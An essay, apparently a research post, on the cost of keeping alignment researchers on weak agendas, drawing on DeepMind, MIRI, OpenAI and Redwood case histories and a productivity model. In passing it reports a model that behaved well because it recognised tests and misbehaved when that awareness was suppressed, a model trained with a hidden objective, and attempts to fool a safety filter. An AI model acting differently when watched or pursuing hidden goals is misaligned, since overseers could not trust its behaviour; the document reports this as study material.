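Nanda and seven colleagues explained the change more fully in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Each project now starts from a problem that matters for safety and measures progress on a "proxy task", which can be tested on today's models and stands in for the real goal. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

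The team admits to "significant tactical errors" in 2024. To avoid repeating them, it tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Seven people working on an unpromising direction for half a year would use 3.5 person-years, compared with about a quarter of a person-year if they stopped after two weeks. The check helps only where two weeks can reveal something, and the team allows longer for slow work such as developing new architectures. It would be little use for the 25-year pieces in Soares's model.

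Most of the people stayed. The first of the team's reports listed in *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, from 2024, had seven authors, and the March 2025 report had eight. Seven of those eight are also listed as authors on the December essay or at least one of two 2026 papers (the essay's author list is in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*, 2025). The eighth may have been doing work that doesn't show up in these author lists. Joshua Engels and Bilal Chughtai joined the team's author lists after March 2025.

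The change was slow even for people who kept their jobs. MATS's mentor profile, *Neel Nanda*, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. About nine months passed before the team announced that it was moving away from sparse autoencoders, and another ten before the first of the two 2026 papers. The team published other work during those 19 months, but a funder who expects results within a year of ending an agenda may still be disappointed.

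The 2026 papers allow a rough judgement of the new work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes classifiers that detect attempts to use Google's model for cyberattacks. The best probes made about as few errors as a classifier based on a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases that were hardest for the probe to a language model seemed to work better than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues say the findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but that their techniques do little to stop an attacker who keeps adapting.

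This work grew out of the failed project. The team had included linear probes as the baseline for sparse autoencoders to beat, and was surprised by how well the probes worked. The earlier research is therefore hard to call wasted, because a test designed to rescue the old agenda suggested part of the new one. Linear probes date from 2016, though, so the team could have run the same test at the start of 2024.

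*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that revises a whole block of text over many passes. Most language models write one word at a time, and people can check their written reasoning for signs of trouble. DiffusionGemma carries information between passes in a form people can't read. By one measure, its longest chain of hidden computation was 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model. The team then cut the hidden information down to a few likely words at each position, and the model performed just as well. Treating those words as readable lowered the ratio to 1.1. The team did this mainly with the logit lens, an interpretability method from 2020, so at least some of their old skills were still useful.

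The team thinks this was better than what the same people would have done with sparse autoencoders, but it is judging its own choice. The case is strongest for the probes, because a real product uses them. Google might have funded some of that work anyway, since it protects the company as well as the public. If so, alignment gained less than the paper suggests.

We also can't value the time spent in 2024 at the rate the team works now. Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability is work at Anthropic, where researchers found that a model behaved well partly because it could tell it was being tested. When they suppressed that awareness with a very simple method, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases instead of none. Nanda says such work became possible only recently, when models became capable enough to recognise tests. An alternative that didn't exist in early 2024 can't be part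 of the opportunity cost of work done then.

Some readers disliked the new direction. Richard Ngo largely repeated his objection to Charbel-Raphaël and added that demanding a theory of impact steers people away from important discoveries. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects more narrowly that researchers who judge methods by whether they beat simple baselines will discard methods that produce understanding but score poorly. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that its own members disagree about how much of it to do. It argues only that the next researcher should probably do practical work, because curiosity already draws too many people to undirected research. Nobody has measured whether one more researcher would contribute more in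 practical work.

### MIRI's researchers

MIRI had worked on alignment theory for longer than any of the other three organisations had existed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had no failed experiment to cite, but they had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built dangerously capable AI. They therefore thought it more urgent to persuade governments to stop or slow AI development. In terms of Soares's model, they thought too little time was left for the long pieces of work.

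In December 2020, MIRI announced that it was winding down a research programme begun in 2017, which had made less progress than MIRI had hoped. A second reduction came about three and a half years later, in mid-2024, when the remaining agent foundations group left. Several of its members planned to carry on independently, and one of them, Abram Demski, has kept publishing alignment theory.

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's technical side as closed, with 10 FTEs. The other three organisations it lists under agent foundations have 8 FTEs between them. By this count, the closure removed more than half of the category's staff. The actual fall in work was probably smaller, because researchers who continue alone rarely appear in a list of organisations.

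An agenda can therefore outlast the group that pursued it. Suppose a funder thought this agenda was weak and wanted its researchers to work on something better. Those who carried on independently would be doing the same research with fewer colleagues and less secure pay, and the funder would have recovered none of the opportunity cost of their time. A funder who thought the agenda was strong would also see a partial loss.

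MIRI's new work could not have employed everyone. McAleese puts its advocacy side at 5 FTEs, and those need not be the same people, since skill in mathematical logic is not much help in explaining AI risk to legislators. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky did move to advocacy, and in 2025 they published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. We can't say whether their later output was better, because we have no common measure for theorems and changes in public opinion.

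### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike as its leaders. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike resigned ten months later, in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups.

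No research result prompted the closure. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. The leaders resigned before the team closed, so it would be wrong to attribute its members' later moves to a judgment that its agenda was weak.

The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, introduced the weak-to-strong problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to AI agents. It had 12 authors, and we can trace most of them:

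| Where they went | Authors |
| --- | --- |
| Joined Anthropic | Jan Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns |
| Published alignment research at OpenAI in 2025, or appear in Arb Research's list of its safety staff | Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Manas Joglekar |
| Founded a company, Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever |
| Started an investment fund | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| Not traced here | Four others |

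At least six of the 12 were therefore still doing alignment research a year or more later. The number is probably higher, because some of the four are likely to be in the field, and Sutskever would say he is. OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, before the team closed.

Researchers with a famous paper are unusually easy to hire, so half is not a safe guess for a less well-known group. Leike started at Anthropic within two weeks of resigning, while a junior researcher from an obscure non-profit might search for months.

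Leike said his new team would work on weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research, among other things. Two years later, Anthropic published the experiment with agents, and Kirchner was an author of its successor. A good part of the agenda therefore survived at a competitor, and OpenAI lost more than the field did. Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI in late 2025 and no public alignment agenda, though the company had several other safety teams.

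It is easier to find what researchers produced after they moved than to compare it with what they would have produced otherwise. Leike and Kirchner co-wrote a 2025 study, listed by Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and tested whether others could discover it. The study is well regarded, but it has about three dozen authors, and there is no way to tell how much of it depended on Leike and Kirchner changing employers.

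### Redwood Research

Redwood's first big project tried to make a language model reliably avoid continuing a story in a way that injured someone. It used adversarial training, in which people searched for prompts that fooled a safety filter and Redwood retrained the filter on what they found. In Redwood's 2022 paper, this doubled the time people needed to find another prompt that fooled the filter.

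Redwood was more critical in its own retrospective later that year. The team had wanted a filter with no detectable failures and had fallen well short. Redwood did not consider the project a proper negative result, because poor training choices might explain the failure. It concluded that the project had been more valuable as a learning experience than as progress on alignment. Redwood then worked on interpretability for a time, and by the end of 2023 its main agenda was control.

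Redwood's leaders may have influenced DeepMind's decision as well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, among others, for making many of the same points earlier. One team's negative results can save another team time, but only if the first team writes them up and the second believes them. DeepMind's researchers had to run their own tests before they changed course.

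### Reassigning a team and closing a group

The cases differ most clearly in where the people went. DeepMind reassigned a team, and nearly all of it went on to work on alignment together. MIRI and OpenAI each ended a group, and their members went to rival companies, independent research, investment or another part of the same employer. Redwood's case is closer to DeepMind's, since the organisation survived and moved to another agenda.

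In an invented example, ten researchers each produce one result a year on a weak agenda and would produce three on a stronger one. Over two years they would produce 20 results by staying, or 52.5 if their employer moved them all to the stronger agenda and each lost three months to retraining. Suppose instead that the group closes, each person needs six months to find a post and settle in, and only half join the stronger agenda while the rest leave the field. They would then produce 22.5 results. With the same six-month delay, closure would produce more results than staying only if more than 44% of them reached the stronger agenda.

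Part of the advantage of reassignment is that colleagues move together. They keep their shared code, know one another's strengths and avoid months of hiring rounds. Kitcher's laboratory head provides the same coordination by moving a whole group at once. Someone who leaves a dissolved group has to find a new place alone, possibly at an organisation where the others wouldn't fit.

Reassigned teams probably don't move very far. Nanda says his team looks first for problems that matter, then keeps those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, such as working with a model's internal activity. This is sensible and fits evidence from other sciences that the further researchers move from their field, the more their work suffers. But it also means the team never seriously tests whether some of its members would do more good in a distant field such as AI governance. When an agenda closes,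 everyone on it has to face that question. MIRI's leaders, who turned from theory to public advocacy, moved much further than anyone at DeepMind seems to have.

An employer also limits which agendas a team can take up. DeepMind's researchers could study Gemini from the inside and put their probes into it, which few outsiders could do. But they could hardly have switched to campaigning against building more powerful models, as MIRI did. A reassigned team moves to the best agenda its employer will support, which may not be the best one available.

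For the funder with three grantees, closing the grants would be more like MIRI's case than DeepMind's, because she has no other project to move the researchers to. She could come closer to reassignment by paying an organisation that works on the stronger agenda to take on all three at once, and ending the old grants only after the researchers have accepted.

### Who tells the stories

These cases are a poor sample because they are well known through the writing of the people involved, and those who wrote the most did well afterwards. "Most people pivot quietly," one commenter wrote when thanking Nanda for the December essay. A researcher who left alignment after an agenda closed and now writes advertising software has little reason to publish a retrospective. Nanda's account of his team's mistakes is unusually frank, but he wrote it while leading a team with a successful new programme.

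The organisation lists have a similar gap. McAleese's technical dataset contains 70 organisations, three of which closed in 2024: MIRI's technical side, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sam Bowman's research group at New York University. It lists no earlier closures. Some groups must have closed before then, so he has presumably missed the ones that left little trace. People would be most likely to scatter after that kind of closure.

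The cases also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of reassignment. DeepMind is rich, has several other safety teams, and does empirical work that uses skills many employers want. MIRI was a small charity doing mathematics that few others do. Some of MIRI's theorists might have left even if it had tried to reassign them to experiments on language models, and other companies would probably have hired most of DeepMind's interpretability team within weeks if DeepMind had dissolved it.

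The kind of selection Wentworth describes could make changes of direction look better than they are. People who move to work with quick, measurable results have more to show after a year than people who move to slower work, regardless of which work is more valuable. The probes for Gemini were finished within a year of the team's announcement. A shift towards deeper theory would look like a failure at that point, even if it later turned out to be right.

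Above all, we don't know what DeepMind's team would have found with two more years on sparse autoencoders, or what Superalignment would have produced with the computing power it was promised. Smith and colleagues concede that it is extremely hard to tell a method's fundamental flaws from ones that more work could fix, and they didn't rule out returning to sparse autoencoders.

Researchers could fill in the missing destinations with a few weeks of work. The three closed organisations in McAleese's data had about 25 FTEs between them. Someone could list their staff from old team pages, find out what each was doing six months, one year and two years later, and ask them how they chose. This would show what share stayed in alignment, how many kept their old topic, and how long the rest took to find a new one. It would also include people who didn't write a post about their move.

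## Estimating what a researcher would produce on a stronger agenda

A funder deciding on a grant has to estimate in advance what the researcher would produce elsewhere. Case histories can show where people went after an agenda closed, but the funder still has to build the estimate from several guesses. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, faced a similar problem in 2023 when it tried to work out how much alignment research a student programme produces per dollar.

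### Research years adjusted for quality

The Center's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, which *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains in detail. One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs meant to fool them). Other work counts for more or less:

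| Factor | What counts as 1 | Some other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time in research | 2,000 hours a year | In proportion |
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average for machine learning research | 10 for a "talented" scientist |
| Relevance of the research avenue | Adversarial robustness | Trojans 10, topics of little relevance to safety 0 |
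| Productivity | Career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Timing | Work done now | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | The chance of still being in AI that year |

Trojans research looks for hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. To get the total for one person, the model multiplies the factors and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs = type × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × timing × chance of staying) dt

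It does this twice, once assuming that the programme runs and once assuming that it doesn't. The difference is the programme's benefit.

For comparison, the modellers also estimated the benefit of paying researchers directly. They estimated that one talented scientist working on trojans for a year, at a cost of $500,000, would produce 84 QARYs. They multiplied the year by 10 for ability and by 10 for relevance, then discounted the resulting 100 to 84 for time and productivity. Several readers were puzzled that one year of work could count as 84. One found that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one, and asked where the factor of 10 came from.

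| Programme | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 |
| One talented scientist on trojans | 170 |
| A student group at a top university | 140 |
| One PhD student on trojans | 35 |
| A summer course on machine learning safety | 19 |
| The Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 4.7 |

These results depend heavily on the relevance weights. Someone who thinks trojans matter no more than adversarial robustness would cut the scientist's figure from 170 to 17. The modellers acknowledge that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's final impact by a factor of 1,000. In their model, a 10% chance of moving someone from a topic weighted 0 to one weighted 100 is worth the same as a 1% chance of moving them to one weighted 1,000, and they think opinions about the weights may well differ by that much. They also varied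 labour costs, fixed costs, students' job prospects and the value of scientists compared with other staff. Only one of those changes, for one programme, altered the cost-effectiveness by a factor of three or more.

The weights are the Center's opinions. The modellers describe most of their assumptions as second-hand guesses, made after a moment's thought and then adjusted for consistency. They say the models should support decisions, not determine them.

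The scientist example also assumes that without the grant she would have worked on something with a relevance of zero, so her time has no opportunity cost. If she would otherwise have worked on a topic with a relevance of 5, the benefit of the grant falls from 84 QARYs to 42, and if she would have worked on another topic with a relevance of 10, the grant has no benefit. A funder with a doubtful agenda faces cases like these, where the researcher is already doing something of value.

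### An estimate for one researcher

Take a researcher who produces 1 unit a year on the weak agenda. The funder wants to know what the same person would produce per year, on average over the next three years, if she ended the grant. Type and ability drop out, because it is the same person on both agendas, and four factors remain:

output after moving = R × q × (1 − t/T) × (1 − d)

R is the ratio of the two agendas' strengths at the margin, q is retained productivity, t is the time lost to retraining out of T total years, and d is the chance that the researcher leaves alignment altogether.

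Suppose a judge whom the funder trusts thinks that one more researcher on the stronger agenda would add 10 times as much as one more on the weaker agenda. Expert judgement is the best source available, since nobody has measured the marginal product of any alignment agenda. The Center's weight of 10 for trojans is also a judgement, but it is a single number for the whole topic, so it doesn't fall as more people join, unlike the marginal products in the square-root example.

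The funder shouldn't take the 10 at face value, because judges make mistakes, and a very high rating is more likely than a modest one to contain a large mistake in the agenda's favour. The usual correction is to shrink the ratio on a log scale. The logarithm of 10 (to base 10) is 1, and the logarithm of 1, which means that the agendas are equally strong, is 0. If the judgement has a reliability of 0.5, half the variation in such judgements reflects real differences and half is error. The best guess is then half of the judged logarithm, or 0.5, and 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.2. In general,

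R = (judged ratio)^reliability

This assumes that the funder had no reason to favour either agenda before she asked, and that both the real differences and the errors follow bell curves on the log scale.

The example uses 0.6 for retained productivity. For established researchers, the best evidence is the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured, which grows with the size of the move. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large public university and found that students who had changed field published about as much as those who hadn't and were cited about as often. So 0.6 may be too low for a junior researcher and too high for a senior one who moves a long way.

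Most people in both studies chose to move. On the other hand, Hill and colleagues attribute part of the penalty to the reputation and contacts that researchers leave behind. Alignment is a small field, so a researcher who changes agenda would keep most of these.

The example assumes that a researcher loses half a year out of three to retraining. Xiang and colleagues found that students who had made an average-sized change of field were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than students who hadn't (the confidence interval is about 1% to 19%). That would add about seven months to a five-year degree if students graduated at a constant rate, but graduations bunch around the usual finishing time, so the delay is probably shorter. Half a year is therefore plausible, but researchers who change agenda may need longer because, unlike PhD students, they usually don't have courses to teach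 them the new field.

The calculation also gives a month lost now the same weight as a month lost later. At the Center's discount rate of 20% a year, early months matter more, so losing the first half-year removes 22% of the three years' value instead of 17%.

The example uses a 20% chance that the researcher leaves alignment. In the case histories, nearly all of the DeepMind team and at least half of the Superalignment authors stayed in the field, but a little-known grantee is probably more likely to leave.

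The funder might be able to reduce the penalty for switching agendas. In the PhD data, applicants who changed field were slightly less likely to be admitted, but a reference from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of that penalty. The reference's effect wasn't statistically significant on the main measure, though it was on two others. The equivalent in alignment would be asking someone on the stronger agenda to vouch for the researcher before her grant ends.

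Multiplying the factors gives:

| Step | Shrunk ratio | Judged ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of agenda strengths | 3.2 | 10 |
| After 60% retained productivity | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| After losing half a year in three | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| After a 20% chance of leaving | 1.3 | 4.0 |

The researcher would produce about 1.3 units a year if she moved and 1 if she stayed, so the field loses about 0.3 units for each year she spends on the weak agenda. Using the judge's ratio of 10 without shrinking it would give a loss of 3 units a year, about 11 times as much. Shrinking the ratio reduces the loss by a much larger factor than it reduces her output from moving, because she produces 1 unit by staying either way.

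The estimate of 3.2 is a median, so the true ratio is as likely to be above it as below. The average is higher because the true ratio can be further above 3.2 than below it. If about two thirds of pairs of agendas differ by less than a factor of three, the average is 4.4 and the final answer is 1.8. A funder who wants the most output on average should use that number, but much of it comes from the small chance that the stronger agenda is far better.

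Changing one factor at a time, and leaving the others as they were, shows which guesses matter most:

| Factor | Pessimistic value | Result | Optimistic value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability of the judgement | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Judged ratio | 3 | 0.7 | 30 | 2.2 |
| Retained productivity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Chance of leaving | 50% | 0.8 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Time lost | 1 year | 1.0 | 3 months | 1.4 |

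The reliability of the judgement matters most, followed by the judged ratio. Both concern how well people can compare agendas. Retraining time matters least, though it is the one a funder could estimate by asking a few people who have switched agendas.

The last three factors multiply to 0.4, so the move is worthwhile only if the shrunk ratio is above 2.5. If the judged ratio is 10, the reliability must be at least 0.4.

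### Can anyone rank agendas reliably?

Nobody seems to have tested whether independent experts rank alignment agendas in the same order. The closest evidence comes from NeurIPS, which twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two committees without telling the second what the first had decided. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as programme chairs and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on a larger one from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

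| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

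NeurIPS committees did better than chance, but rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The results hardly changed between the two experiments, even though the conference had grown more than fivefold. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025, and its simulation with three reviewers per paper reproduced the disagreement rate that NeurIPS had found in 2021.

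Some of the disagreement was harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of split decisions to explain them, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. An agenda that a funder is thinking of closing may not be borderline.

Picking out the best papers was much harder. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists, which was 8% better than chance. A funder who wants to move researchers to the single best agenda has a similar task.

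Reviewers seem to be better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work. Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' quality scores had no detectable relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but detectable, at 0.22. But the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a poor measure of value, especially for alignment, where the aim is to reduce a risk. If the pattern carries over, though, a funder's view that an agenda is poor deserves more trust than her view about which of the better ones is best.

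The 2014 reviewers also judged whether a paper might have a major impact, which is closer to what a funder would want to know. The two committees' judgments correlated at only 0.27, perhaps partly because each reviewer had only two answers to choose from.

A single judge probably does worse than a committee. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. A coin toss would give 50%. If scores follow bell curves, the chance that two reviewers agree is

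½ + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation between them, so 61% implies a correlation of about 0.34. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate is higher. In their model, about half of the variation in one reviewer's score, after allowing for how generous that reviewer is, comes from an opinion that other reviewers don't share.

With k judges whose errors are independent, the reliability of their average is

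kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three reviewers at 0.34 each should reach about 0.61, close to what the NeurIPS committees achieved, so the formula seems to work in practice. These are the results for the researcher in the example, with a judged ratio of 10:

| Reliability | Where the figure comes from | Shrunk ratio | Output after moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.27 | Two committees rating impact, 2014 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
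| 0.34 | Two reviewers comparing papers | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.50 | The assumption in the example | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.59 | Two committees rating quality, 2021 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.76 | Six independent judges at 0.34 each | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.00 | A perfect judge | 10 | 4.0 |

So a funder should probably leave a researcher on her current agenda if only one person has estimated that the other agenda is 10 times better, but should probably move her if six people independently gave estimates averaging 10. Asking five more people takes a few days of their time, which is little compared with three years of a researcher's time.

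The average has to be taken on the log scale, though, and alignment experts sometimes disagree even about which agenda is better. If one judge thinks the second agenda is 10 times better and another thinks it is 10 times worse, the average ratio is 1. The researcher would then produce 0.4 units a year by moving, less than half of what she produces now. A funder who had asked only the first judge would have estimated 4 units a year and wrongly favored the move.

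Independent judges are also hard to find, because people who judge alignment agendas read the same posts, attend the same events and often learned the subject from one another. They may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, a point Cortes and Lawrence make about their own conference. For example, two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Agreement between judges therefore probably overstates how well they judge an agenda's value.

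Ranking agendas could still be easier than ranking papers. A judge can look at years of an agenda's output, and a funder can choose the judge, whereas a conference needs thousands of reviewers. Reliability is also higher when the true differences between the things being compared are larger. Suppose judges are typically wrong by a factor of three (half a unit on the log scale). Reliability is then 0.5 if the true differences between agendas are also typically a factor of three, and 0.8 if they are typically a factor of 10. At 0.8, the researcher in the example would produce 2.5 units by moving.

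This is probably the main reason why people who believe agendas differ hugely are so much more willing to close the weak ones. They may be right, but their belief comes from the same kind of judgement it is supposed to justify. Papers can at least be judged on finished work, whereas someone ranking agendas has to guess what research will find.

Researchers are not much better at judging their own papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed people who submitted papers in 2021. Respondents typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of submissions were accepted. When co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about which of two was better about a third of the time.

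### How much people differ, and what their records show

A researcher's ability cancels out when comparing two agendas, but it affects the size of the loss. In the example, a year on the weak agenda loses about 0.3 units. For a researcher who is 10 times as productive on either agenda, it loses about 3 units. A funder with limited time should therefore think hardest about her most productive grantee's choice of agenda.

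Benjamin Todd recalled biomedical researchers who thought that the best scientists often produce far more than the rest. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says it might be reasonable to claim that ability varies by several orders of magnitude once publication records exist, but the modellers would be much less confident about predicting who will do well. They used values between 0.9 and 1.5 for the average participants in student programmes. They applied a factor of 10 only to the scientist and PhD student whom a funder picks directly, assuming that the funder can reliably pick unusually productive people.

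The funder in our example is in between, because her grantees have records only on the weak agenda. A record reflects the person, the agenda and luck, and she can see only their combined effect. Suppose two researchers each produce one result a year, the first on an agenda where the average person produces half a result and the second on one where the average person produces two. Relative to their peers, the first is four times as productive as the second, but a funder who compared only their results would treat them as equals.

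The records of people working on hard problems tend to understate their ability. Alice, in Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, is an example. He writes that if she had continued with her hard problem, her funders might have seen the lack of results and stopped paying her. Her decision to stop was good and is evidence of research taste. Bob's record may overstate his ability, because he might struggle on an agenda where progress is slow.

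Studies of scientists who change topic run into the same difficulty. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less often than others in the first 12 years of their careers, and more often later. Switching might hurt young scientists, but the study also suggests that some of them switch because their first topic was too hard to be productive in. If so, their poor records are partly due to the topic, and moving them might be the best thing a funder could do. For senior researchers, the pattern is weak evidence that they stay productive after switching, although productive people may find it easier to get support for something new.

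Comparing each researcher with others on the same agenda would remove some of the distortion, but the smallest agendas have too few people for a meaningful average. A funder could instead use evidence that depends less on the agenda, such as the researcher's explanation of which of their own ideas they have dropped and why, or a small paid project on the stronger agenda, assessed by someone already working on that agenda. MATS has had difficulty predicting which applicants would do well, so these tests may also predict poorly.

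### Researchers who believe in their agenda

Many alignment researchers would object to the whole calculation. They would say that people do their best work on ideas they believe in, and that a researcher who joins an agenda because her funding ran out will do mediocre work there, however good the agenda is.

The objection is mainly about q, retained productivity. The 10 compares one more researcher on each agenda, and the people on the stronger agenda presumably believe in it. A newcomer who doesn't will produce less than the judge had in mind. Her lack of enthusiasm may also raise d, since it makes her more likely to take a job outside alignment. It shouldn't affect R, unless her belief in the weak agenda is evidence that it is better than the judge thinks.

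Suppose her lack of belief in the stronger agenda halves the share of her productivity she retains, from 60% to 30%. At the shrunk ratio of 3.2, she would produce 0.6 units a year by moving, so she should stay. If the funder takes the judge's ratio of 10 at face value, she would produce 2.0 and should move. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how far the funder trusts the ranking. For the move to be worthwhile, she has to retain at least 47% of her productivity at a ratio of 3.2, or 15% at a ratio of 10.

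No study seems to have measured how much belief in an agenda affects a researcher's output, in alignment or elsewhere. The PhD students who changed field give the objection some indirect support. They wanted to change, and they published about as much as others afterwards. This is consistent with willing movers losing little output, but it doesn't show what happens to unwilling ones. The reluctance of Myers's NIH scientists to change topic also gives the objection some indirect support.

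But belief can follow success as well as cause it. Bob becomes more committed to debate because he is getting results, and he might become equally committed to another topic if it went well. The DeepMind team believed in sparse autoencoders, then changed its mind after running its own test. Belief may help someone work hard, but it is weak evidence that an agenda is good, given how far the NeurIPS authors overrated their own papers.

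A funder can test how a particular researcher would adapt by offering a three-month trial on the stronger agenda and keeping the old grant open in the meantime. Suppose half of all researchers would retain 90% of their productivity and half would retain 30%, so that the average is still 60%. Closing the grant and moving everyone gives an average of 1.3 units a year, as before. Suppose instead that the trial shows which group each researcher is in, and that those in the second group return to the old agenda, having produced nothing for three months. Those who move then produce 1.9 units a year and those who return produce 0.9, for an average of 1.4.

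The trial gains only about a tenth in this example, but it also protects against a wrong ranking of the agendas. After three months on the stronger agenda, a researcher can tell the funder whether it looks as good as it did from outside. If several researchers are unimpressed, that is evidence about the agenda as well as about the researchers.
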